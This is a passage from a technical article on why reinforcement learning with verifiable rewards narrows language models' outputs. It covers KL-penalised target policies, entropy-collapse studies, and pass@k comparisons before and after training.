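This makes partial credit risky. If each of the sixteen wrong answers earned 0.1, they would together earn 1.6 out of a total of 4.6, and the policy would settle at an error rate of 35%.

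In practice, the algorithm estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. For example, a group of eight might contain two A responses, one B and five errors. Each A reward becomes 1/(2/8) = 4 and the B reward becomes 8, so each method receives a total of 8. A method missing from the group still receives nothing.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one outcome. If the outcome is the final answer to a mathematics problem, all correct responses share it, and the scaling treats them alike. If the outcome is the full text, almost every response is unique, and the scaling again treats them alike. To protect alternative methods, the algorithm would need each response labelled by method, and the same labelling problem arises in measuring those methods.

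Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid answers that a program can tell apart. They trained Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, and measured the share of valid answers that its samples recovered. Compared with GRPO, the scaling raised recovery from 16% to 44% on puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing block structures, and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions. The 44% on cause and effect is the best result from fifteen combinations of group size and limit on the scaling. All fifteen beat GRPO, but the lowest recovered 18%. The correction can therefore work when outcomes are easy to identify, which is rarely true of long mathematical arguments.

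### The best policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty breaks the tie among always-correct policies. With a reference model, here the base model, and a penalty strength β, training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / ref(y)]

where π(y) and ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to response y, and r(y) is its reward. To find the maximum, write r(y) as β ln exp(r(y)/β) and combine the two sums:

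J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

Let Z be the sum of ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z turns these products into a probability distribution, which can be called the target:

target(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting it gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π, target)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the target itself.

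In the running example with β = 0.1, the factor for a correct answer is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the factor for a wrong one is 1. The total probability of the wrong answers falls from 64% to less than 0.01%. The same factor multiplies A, B and C, so they keep their proportions and end at 83%, 14% and 3%. As β approaches zero, the target approaches Dymetman's filtered model.

The same β can have very different effects on different problems. If the base model solved a problem once in 100,000 attempts, the target at β = 0.1 would solve it 18% of the time. In the running example, a β of 0.36 would be enough for a 90% success rate. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a desired success rate and calculating β from it, which requires an estimate of how often the base model succeeds.

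The target keeps A's lead at 6, whereas plain gradient ascent raises it to 80 by the time the success rate reaches 90%. The results differ because the first describes where a penalised run should end and the second describes the path of an unpenalised run. A run with a small penalty may also follow the unpenalised path for a long time. The penalty's upward push on B's score is proportional to both β and B's current probability, so a method that has nearly disappeared recovers slowly.

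### When correct answers earn different rewards

Differences in reward change the target sharply. For any two responses, the ratio of their target probabilities is their ratio in the reference model multiplied by exp(difference in reward / β). Suppose that a reward model gives B a score of 0.9, while A and C still score 1.0:

| β | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 16 |
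| 0.01 | 97% | 0.0007% | 3.2% | 130,000 |

B was originally five times as likely as C, but at β = 0.01 B has almost vanished while C remains. When the penalty is weak, a slight preference for one style therefore almost eliminates another.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this formula to argue that the usual objective itself defines a collapsed target, so even perfect training with unlimited computing power would produce a narrow policy. They calculate that at β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equally likely responses more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. An entropy bonus without a KL penalty gives a target policy with the same exponential form.

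This part of GX-Chen and colleagues' argument applies to RLHF but not to RLVR with rewards of 1 or 0, where their claim is weaker. They call a target diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability. The 83%, 14% and 3% target doesn't meet this standard, but its imbalance comes from the base model, and the objective leaves it unchanged. If a real RLVR run raises A's lead over the second most likely response far above 6 to 1, the ideal target can't explain the increase.

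The formula also suggests a remedy. Two responses are equally likely in the target if the rarer one earns extra reward equal to β × ln(ratio of their reference probabilities). GX-Chen and colleagues' mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA) adds this bonus to every response above a quality threshold, using a good response with high reference probability as the anchor. In the running example at β = 0.1, A keeps its reward of 1, B gets 1.18 and C gets 1.34. The target then gives A, B and C one third each.

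In a test of MARA, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to answer either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Without MARA, all but one of the runs across a range of penalty strengths collapsed onto a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model favoured. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers almost equally often.

A second test used creative prompts and a reward model. The average number of distinct kinds of response was 3.96 with GRPO, 4.14 with MARA using the usual penalty, and 4.62 with MARA using a different form of the penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so even the larger gain is uncertain. MARA did not score higher than GRPO on an embedding-based measure of diversity.

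For long responses, the bonus may also reward an unusual wording of method A as much as an unusual method, because it depends on the probability of the whole text. A response that is 100 nats less likely than the anchor would gain 4 points at β = 0.04, four times the reward for being correct.

### When the policy cannot match the target

The target is the best of all possible distributions, but a real model can represent only some of them. Dymetman argues that this limitation, combined with a small β, pushes training towards a few memorised answers. A model can produce one fixed answer just by making one token very likely at each position, but to reproduce the filtered model it must get the probabilities right at every point where correct responses diverge.

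A weak penalty does little to stop this. In the running example, the filtered model has a KL divergence of 1.02 nats from the base model, and a policy that always uses A has 1.20. At β = 0.001, the extra divergence lowers the penalized reward by 0.00018. If keeping B and C made the policy wrong even 0.02 percentage points more often, the policy would score higher using only A.

Dymetman demonstrates the problem with a tiny model that writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. Of the 27 possible sequences, the nine that begin and end with the same token are correct. The model chooses the third token based only on the second, so it can't generally ensure that the third matches the first. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by repeating the previous token. At β = 0.01, training put 99.6% on 000 alone.

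The model's limitation explains the first concentration but not the second. A policy that varied the first token and then copied it would be just as accurate as one that always wrote 000, and would incur a smaller penalty. Gradient ascent did not find this better policy. Dymetman also found collapse at small β in an unrestricted version of the model, which could represent the target. Starting that version from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem, so the outcome also depends on the training path.

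In the restricted model, one policy fitted to cover all nine correct sequences covered them much better, but it was right only 39% of the time, compared with about 35% for the base model. Preserving coverage this way eliminated almost all the gain in accuracy.

These cases help to clarify a dispute about the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. The usual objective minimises the reverse form, which averages over the policy's own responses and so does little to penalise the policy for never producing a particular method. The forward form averages over the target's responses, so the penalty for missing a method that the target uses is heavy. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to the reverse form, as does *Beyond Mode Collapse*. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that both forms have the same minimum if the model is flexible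 enough to match the target. This is correct, but it doesn't cover a model that can't match the target or a training run that never reaches it. Kruszewski and colleagues avoid the usual objective by taking the filtered model as an explicit target and training towards it with other divergences.

### Possible answers and sampled answers

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the formula for the target. It points out that the target gives every response some probability if the reference does, and concludes that a policy trained with a KL penalty cannot collapse onto a few responses.

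The premise is true, but it guarantees little. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so an ordinary language model keeps every response possible even without a penalty. To learn from a response, the policy has to sample it often enough during training.

With equal rewards, the target passes this test fairly well. C's probability rises from 1% to 2.8%, so the share of groups of eight without C falls from 92% to 80%. In the unpenalised run, C's probability has fallen to 0.2% by the time the success rate reaches 90%, and 98% of groups don't include it. With unequal rewards and β = 0.01, B would appear in only about one in 8,500 groups of 16. At β = 0.001, its probability would be below 10⁻⁴⁴, too low for any feasible amount of sampling to produce it.

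*ANCORA* (2026), which trains models on tasks such as writing formal specifications, gives an example. If a policy produces valid output once in 256 attempts, about 97% of groups of eight attempts contain no valid output and so produce no reward-driven update. *SAGE* (2026) finds a similar problem in the formula for the target. Because reward multiplies the reference probability, rare correct responses still have low probability even when they earn full reward.

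### Finite samples, shared parameters and missing penalties

These calculations use exact averages, but a real update estimates them from a few rollouts. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that random sampling errors can cause narrowing even when they cancel out on average. Suppose two correct methods each have a probability of 0.5, and a noisy update is equally likely to move them to 0.6 and 0.4 or to 0.4 and 0.6. The average probability of each method is still 0.5, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in both cases. The next update starts from the new probabilities, so nothing pulls the policy back to an even split.

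Huang and colleagues prove the general result for a simplified procedure in which a model repeatedly trains on its own samples and every sample earns the same reward. Expected entropy falls as long as the entropy curve bends downwards along each possible update. This condition may not always hold, and even when it does, a single update can raise entropy. The theorem also applies when every sample earns −1, so expected entropy falls under the same condition even if training penalises every sampled response. In their experiment with that reward, entropy occasionally dropped by especially large amounts, as they had predicted.

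Noise may also explain why a minority of the collapsed runs in the test with the answers 1 and 2 settled on 2. Most settled on 1, as gradient ascent would predict. Neither the ideal target nor the exact gradient favours the less likely of two equally rewarded answers, but lucky samples early in training could give it the lead. Repeating a run with different random seeds helps to separate noise from a systematic bias towards likely answers, because the bias should produce the same winner each time and noise should sometimes change it.

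The softmax calculation gives each response its own score, but a language model computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, which makes the effects of training harder to analyse. If A and B begin with the same ten lines of algebra, rewarding A also makes the start of B more likely, whereas if they differ from the first token, rewarding A tends to make B less likely. Training on one problem also changes the policy on others, so a method that disappears from the answers to one problem might survive in the model because it is the main method for another. The formulas don't show how these effects combine in a model with billions of parameters.

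The KL formula may not apply. Many RLVR runs set β to zero, so infinitely many policies tie again, and the result depends on the starting point, the update rule and chance. Runs that do use a penalty usually stop long before the optimum, and some, like R1-Zero's, replace the reference model during training. If A's lead had grown from 6 to 20 by the time of a replacement, the new target would preserve a lead of 20.

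## Token entropy in logged training runs

Most training programs record token entropy at every step, so researchers can compare the predicted narrowing with real runs. In many runs, entropy falls almost to zero while accuracy rises, a pattern researchers call entropy collapse. One influential interpretation is that training gains accuracy by using up a limited supply of entropy, which would mean that a run stops improving once its entropy is gone.

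### An early fall and a fitted law

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, applied reinforcement learning to 11 pretrained models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models trained on mathematics and programming problems with automatic checkers, using GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME. The basic runs had no KL penalty or entropy bonus, so the objective had no term to counteract narrowing.

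Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and then kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, a third of the way through training, those shares had reached 94% and 93%.

Cui and colleagues found that one formula fitted all of these runs closely:

R = −a exp(H) + b

In the formula R = b − a·exp(H), R is accuracy on validation problems, H is token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. Exp(H) converts entropy into an effective number of options, so accuracy rises linearly, by a for each effective option that disappears. At H = 0, only one option is left and accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a.

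For example, if a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, the formula gives an accuracy of 27% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 38% at 0.1 nats and 40% at zero. A run that has reached 0.1 nats can therefore gain only about two more percentage points.

Fitted to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, the formula also predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps from the entropy at each step, with a typical error of about one percentage point. For Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO, RLOO and PRIME all followed the same curve. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the constants a and b changed smoothly with model size, which suggests that results from small models could predict the ceilings of larger ones.

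A close fit between entropy and accuracy doesn't show that accuracy rises because entropy falls. Both change quickly at first and slowly later, so a simple curve can connect them even if neither causes the other. Part of the connection is also arithmetic, because incorrect responses generally have higher token entropy, and the average falls as they become rarer. But removing errors alone would leave the entropy of correct responses unchanged, so when average entropy falls almost to zero, correct responses must have lost entropy too.

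Cui and colleagues say the law may not be universal, because other researchers saw different patterns with other starting models or with responses the policy hadn't generated. Cui's team attributes the ceiling to the collapse of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself. When they changed the update to slow the collapse, accuracy rose above that of the ordinary runs, so the ceiling is a forecast for ordinary runs and not a limit on what the model can learn.

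### Why entropy falls

The change in entropy at one position in a response follows from the softmax formula. Let zᵢ be the score of token i, usually called its logit, and pᵢ its probability. Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount Δzᵢ. Because the softmax divides by a total over all tokens, the log-probability of token i changes by its own logit change minus the average logit change:

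Δ ln pᵢ ≈ Δzᵢ − Σ pₖ Δzₖ

A small change in a log-probability is the change in the probability divided by the probability, so

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ (Δzᵢ − Σ pₖ Δzₖ)

Entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Its change has two parts, −Σ Δpᵢ ln pᵢ and −Σ Δpᵢ. The second is zero because the probabilities still sum to 1. Substituting for Δpᵢ in the first gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ pᵢ (Δzᵢ − Σ pₖ Δzₖ) ln pᵢ = −Cov(ln p, Δz)

Entropy falls when the covariance, weighted by the token probabilities, is positive, which means that likely tokens tend to get larger logit increases than unlikely ones.

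If the update raises only token i's logit, by δ, the change in entropy is −δ pᵢ (ln pᵢ + H). This is negative when pᵢ is greater than exp(−H), which is one divided by the effective number of options. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03 nats, so the threshold is 0.36. Raising the first token's logit by 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.017 nats. Raising the third token's logit by 0.1 increases entropy by about 0.012 nats, and lowering it by 0.1 reduces entropy by about the same amount. Training can therefore lower entropy by rewarding likely tokens or by penalising unlikely ones.

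The formula also applies to whole responses. In the running example, the dividing line is a probability of 7%. Raising the score of method A, which has a probability of 30%, lowers entropy, while raising the score of B or C increases it.

The next step connects the logits to the reward. Under plain gradient ascent, with a separate logit for each option, Δzᵢ = η pᵢ Aᵢ, where η is the learning rate and Aᵢ is the advantage. This is the rule that made A's score rise six times as fast as B's. As *CE-GPPO* (2025) notes in its version of the derivation, it assumes that the advantages average zero under the policy. Entropy then changes by

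ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln p, pA)

Natural gradient ascent adjusts for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. It gives Δzᵢ = η Aᵢ, so the last term becomes A instead of pA.

Under both versions, entropy should fall when the policy's likely choices are also its better ones. Cui and colleagues tested the first version by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and treating each whole response as one choice. The covariance stayed positive and followed a curve similar to the fall in entropy, starting high and then levelling off. It was larger for easy prompts, where the policy's likely responses were more often right.

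A few tokens had far more influence than the rest. At the first step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance term of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, therefore limit updates from the most influential tokens.

### An apparent conflict over the covariance formula

Two later studies reached seemingly conflicting results on whether the formula works. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on about 17,000 problems. They found generally small rank correlations between the changes in entropy and each of the two advantage-based covariances, which they calculated during training. Yu and colleagues found that the covariance formula explained 94% of the variation in entropy changes (R² = 0.937). It correctly predicted the direction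 of change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved checkpoints, with a median error of 12.7%.

The studies tested different steps of the derivation. Yu and colleagues measured the logit changes between checkpoints and put them into Cov(ln p, Δz). Jin and colleagues used advantages in place of the logit changes. Yu and colleagues' formula is a calculus approximation that must hold for any small enough change, whatever caused it. Jin and colleagues' version also requires the optimiser to change each logit in the assumed proportion to its advantage.

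Real training breaks that assumption in several ways. Jin and colleagues point to AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which, unlike plain gradient ascent, rescales each parameter's step using averages of recent gradients. Tokens also share parameters, so rewarding one token changes the logits of others, and clipping cancels some updates.

The clipping limit can determine whether entropy rises or falls during training. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), entropy rose throughout training when GRPO stopped pushing a token down once the token's probability had fallen 10% from its value at sampling. With limits of 20% or more, entropy fell almost to zero. The formula that predicts entropy from advantages alone has no term for this limit. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also reports that entropy in its runs contradicted the advantage-based prediction and depended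 on clipping. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the derivation by writing the logit change in terms of clipping events.

The studies also differ in time scale. Jin and colleagues correlated noisy changes during training, while Yu and colleagues compared checkpoints much further apart. An advantage-based covariance could track the overall decline in entropy, as it did for Cui and colleagues, without predicting the change at the next step. The high R² confirms the arithmetic linking logits to entropy but doesn't show why the logits changed as they did.

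### Positive and negative advantages

Jin and colleagues tested the cause of entropy collapse more directly by leaving out part of the update. A positive advantage raises the sampled token's logit and lowers the others. Likely tokens are sampled most often, so these updates tend to make them even more likely. A negative advantage lowers the sampled token's logit, which usually moves probability to the alternatives. Jin and colleagues therefore predicted that positive advantages cause most of the collapse.

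The table shows selected results. Accuracy and pass@64 are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 responses per problem. Both come from the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025. Entropy is a smoothed value from the end of training, except in the first row, where it comes from 1,000 training prompts.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Token entropy (nats) | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
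| Before training | 0.366 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, 1 update per batch of rollouts | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, 4 updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 4 updates, positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| 4 updates, negative advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
| 4 updates, entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| 1 update, 616 problems from the largest clusters | 0.024 | 45.1% | 69.6% |
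| 1 update, 616 problems chosen at random | 0.029 | 41.2% | 71.8% |

When training used only positive advantages, Qwen's entropy ended slightly lower than in the ordinary run with four updates. When it used only negative advantages, entropy more than doubled from its starting level. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern, with entropy ending at 0.03 nats for positive advantages only and 2.18 nats for negative advantages only. Both restricted Qwen runs were two to three percentage points less accurate than the ordinary run, so both kinds of update contribute to accuracy.

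The negative-only result doesn't contradict the theorem by Huang and colleagues, in which expected entropy falls even when every response earns −1. When all responses earn the same reward, only sampling noise moves the policy, whereas Jin and colleagues pushed down only the worse responses, which gave the update a consistent direction.

The amount of training data also affected entropy. Jin and colleagues grouped the training problems by similarity and took 616 from the nine largest groups. Training on these gave an average accuracy of 45.1%, compared with 44.1% from all 17,000. A random set of 616 gave only 41.2%, so the choice of problems mattered. The clustered set gave lower coverage than the full set, with pass@64 almost five percentage points lower.

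### Wording and overconfidence

Token entropy was a good guide to how varied the wording was. Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen model with four settings, ranging from a penalty on entropy to a fairly strong entropy bonus, and repeatedly sampled answers to AIME 2024 problems. The average correlation between token entropy and the diversity of n-grams was 0.87. For the Llama model, the rank correlation was 0.89. The n-grams were at most five tokens long, so these figures don't show whether the policy kept different solution methods.

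Models with lower entropy were also more overconfident. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token that each model gave to its own correct and incorrect responses. Before training, the average was clearly higher for correct responses. GRPO raised both averages and narrowed the gap between them. The effect was strongest in the run that penalised entropy, weaker in ordinary GRPO, and weaker still in the runs with entropy bonuses.

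The general rise in confidence is almost the same fact as the fall in entropy, since a policy with lower token entropy must give higher probabilities, on average, to the tokens it writes. Jin and colleagues also found that confidence rose more for wrong responses than for right ones. A reader who used the model's probabilities to spot mistakes would therefore see a smaller difference between right and wrong responses.

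This measure is weaker than a usual test of calibration, which checks whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The gap could also shrink without making right and wrong responses harder to tell apart. If their averages fall from 0.3 and 0.5 nats to 0.03 and 0.05, the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, but the ratio of the averages stays the same. How well the model separates right responses from wrong ones depends on how much the two distributions overlap. A direct test would measure how often a right response gets a higher probability than a wrong response to the same question.

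### Six objectives at two model sizes

Yu and colleagues compared six training objectives on Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters: GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO and GTPO. EP-GRPO uses token entropy to weight advantages, and GTPO limits how much negative updates raise entropy. Each run made one pass through the same 8,000 problems, with eight rollouts per prompt. The table gives the 3B result first and the 7B result second. Accuracy and pass@64 are for MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy is based on one response per problem, in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

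| Objective | Accuracy | Pass@64 | Method retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.6% / 36.0% | 92.8% / 94.8% | 100% / 100% |
| GRPO | 63.8% / 71.8% | 93.0% / 93.0% | 94.2% / 89.6% |
| DAPO | 64.4% / 77.2% | 91.2% / 92.6% | 91.1% / 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% / 72.8% | 93.2% / – | 96.0% / 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% / 68.6% | 93.6% / 94.0% | 94.8% / 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4% / 73.2% | 93.2% / 94.8% | 99.9% / 96.2% |
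| GTPO | 61.0% / 71.0% | 85.6% / 89.6% | 83.7% / 85.9% |

Runs that kept more entropy didn't consistently end with higher accuracy. GTPO's entropy was close to zero after a quarter of the run, yet its final accuracy was within three percentage points of GRPO's at both model sizes. At 3B, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the highest accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but was less accurate. The ranking also depended on the test. At 7B, KL-Cov had the lowest accuracy on MATH500 but the highest average over five benchmarks.

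Failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models. To make sure that harder questions didn't cause the difference, Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 40 to 57 questions per model that had enough responses of both kinds. The estimated entropy was still higher for failed responses in every model, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero difference in all but the two GTPO models. These comparisons leave out questions that a model almost always gets right or wrong.

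Method retention, which Yu and colleagues call mode retention, fell in every trained model, but only to between 83.7% and 99.9%. The models therefore kept most of their variety of methods even with near-zero token entropy. They could do so because token entropy is an average over a long response. A 1,000-token response that averages 0.005 nats per token has 5 nats of sequence entropy, while a choice among ten equally common methods needs only 2.3 nats. That choice might depend on a few tokens where the solution branches, even if nearly every other token is predictable.

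Models that kept more methods also tended to have higher pass@64. The rank correlation was 0.81 across only six models at 3B and 1.00 across only five at 7B. GTPO was lowest on both measures at both sizes. Yu and colleagues call the association exploratory.

Each objective had only one run at each size, with a single random seed, and all the models were Qwen2.5. An accuracy of 64% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance could explain much of the ranking at 3B. The results make a strong general link between entropy and accuracy unlikely, but they can't rule out a weak one. Other model families may also retain different shares of their methods.

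Entropy alone wouldn't explain the failure of the 7B Clip-Cov run, which dropped to 0.2% accuracy on MATH500 within 400 steps. The table shows its figures from before the failure. Its responses grew to the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. With nearly every rollout wrong, there was little reward signal to help the policy recover. *What Broke & Why* describes a different failure, in which a run kept its entropy but its accuracy zigzagged instead of improving steadily.

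### Whether accuracy is bought with entropy

The strongest evidence against the budget interpretation is the run in which Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting level. Their entropy bonus grew stronger when entropy fell below 0.366 nats and weaker when it rose above that target. Entropy dropped at first, recovered and then fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose from 10.0% to 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. If accuracy depended only on entropy, as in the fitted law, restoring the starting entropy should have removed the gain.

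However, preserving entropy barely improved accuracy in mathematics. Over the five mathematics benchmarks, the entropy-preserving run averaged 45.4% and the ordinary run 45.0%, although their final entropies differed by a factor of 17. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test outside the training data, the entropy-preserving run scored 6.3% and the ordinary run 12.4%. Across all the Qwen runs, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.80 on LiveCodeBench and between −0.29 and +0.12 on the mathematics benchmarks. On an instruction-following test, the correlation was positive for Qwen and negative for Llama, so no single relationship between entropy and accuracy fits all these results.

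A theoretical result helps explain why a smooth curve can still appear. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, analyse natural gradient ascent with rewards of 1 or 0. Along the resulting training path, the policy's distance from the optimum depends only on its current and target accuracy. Since all correct responses have the same advantage, their scores rise equally and their proportions relative to one another don't change.

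In the running example, raising the success rate from 36% to 90% along this path lowers total entropy from 2.62 to 1.08 nats, while A, B and C keep their original shares of the correct responses. Accuracy and entropy are perfectly linked here, although only incorrect responses have become less likely. Plain gradient ascent to the same success rate ends at 0.68 nats. The further drop of 0.40 nats comes from favouring A over B and C, which does not improve accuracy.

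Very low entropy can stop a run from improving, because GRPO gets no reward signal from a group of identical rollouts. Very high entropy makes useful attempts rarer, because the model's choices become more random. In the clipping experiments of *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, performance was best when entropy stayed in a stable range between these extremes.

In ordinary runs, accuracy usually rises as entropy falls, partly because the model makes fewer errors and partly because the same updates make likely tokens likelier. But a given gain in accuracy doesn't require a fixed loss of entropy, since training can preserve much of the entropy without giving up the gain in mathematics. Most solution methods can also remain after a large drop in entropy.

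## Repeated sampling before and after training

Token entropy doesn't show which problems a policy can still solve, so researchers also compare pass@k before and after training. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt per problem, the trained model usually solves more problems than the base model, but with hundreds of attempts, the base model often overtakes it. Researchers disagree about whether this means that RLVR only makes existing abilities more reliable, or that pass@k is a poor test of ability.

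### How the curves cross

Two problems are enough to make the pass@k curves cross. Suppose the base model solves an easy problem in 30% of attempts and a hard one in 2%. Training raises the rate on the easy problem to 90% and lowers the rate on the hard one to 0.1%. The average pass@k over the two problems is then:

| k | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
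| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 64 | 86% | 53% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |
| 4,096 | 100% | 99% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at k = 7. By then it has a 92% chance of having solved the easy problem, so the comparison depends on the hard one. The model needed 35 attempts for an even chance of solving the hard problem before training and needs 693 afterwards. At k = 4,096 the two models are almost level again, so the trained model can still solve the hard problem despite the drop in pass@256.

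*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains why training might make a rare correct solution rarer, even though wrong answers never earn a reward. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct solution and so produce no reward-driven update. Updates from easier problems still change parameters that all problems share, which can make the rare solution less likely before training has reinforced it. The losses should therefore occur mainly on problems that the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts.

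Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad problems with a modified GRPO. On problems where all eight samples from the base model failed, Zhou replaced the reward update with a KL penalty towards the base model. Over three random seeds, both pass@1 and pass@256 ended higher than with ordinary GRPO, which suggests that drift from the base model on these problems had been reducing coverage.

### The base model's lead

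Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR in three areas. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, along with versions that another project trained with GRPO. They also tested two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. For programming, they tested CodeR1-Zero, which has 7 billion parameters, and DeepCoder-14B. For visual reasoning, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems.

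Yue and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same prompts, without worked examples. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Responses could run to 16,384 tokens, or about twice that for the DeepCoder pair. In mathematics, the team drew 128 responses per problem on the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on small, hard ones such as AIME 2024.

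The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO-32B started almost 30% ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but fell behind at larger k. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning.

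The trained models also solved few problems that their base models had missed. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed.

Coverage fell further as training continued. The table follows Qwen2.5-7B as Yue and colleagues trained it with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and tested it on 821 others:

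| Training step | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With 128 prompts per step, the full run went through the 2,000 problems about 29 times. After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones. Much of the later loss may therefore come from repeating a small set of problems, and a run with more varied problems might lose less.

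The early results are also more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and on MATH500 all six trained models had slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. The REINFORCE++ model also did slightly better than the base model on the Omni-MATH problems. Training with 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 slightly improved pass@k at large k. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although such a penalty might be expected to protect coverage.

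Yue and colleagues used perplexity to check whether the base model could have produced the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −ln(probability) per token. They took 16 responses from each model to two AIME problems. The base model gave the trained model's responses low perplexities, similar to those of its own most typical responses. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model.

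This test covers only two problems, and averaging over tokens can hide a rare step. A 1,000-token response that averages 0.3 nats per token has a perplexity of 1.35. If one crucial token had a probability of one in a million, the perplexity would rise only to 1.37, yet the base model would almost never write that response. Low perplexity shows that the base model gives most of the tokens a high probability, but not that it would be likely to produce the crucial one.

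### Lucky answers and sound reasoning

A model can reach a correct final answer without solving the problem, and repeated sampling gives it more chances to do so. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly 1,024 times per problem would produce at least one correct answer on 64% of problems. Models don't guess uniformly, but one correct answer in a thousand samples is still weak evidence that a model can solve the problem. Programming tests are much harder to pass by luck, so the crossing there is stronger evidence.

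Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved, those it got right in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of its 25 hardest solved problems, and the trained model on 23 of its 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18. The base model reasoned soundly on 5 of its 7 hardest solved problems, with one other unclear, and the trained model on 4 of its 6.

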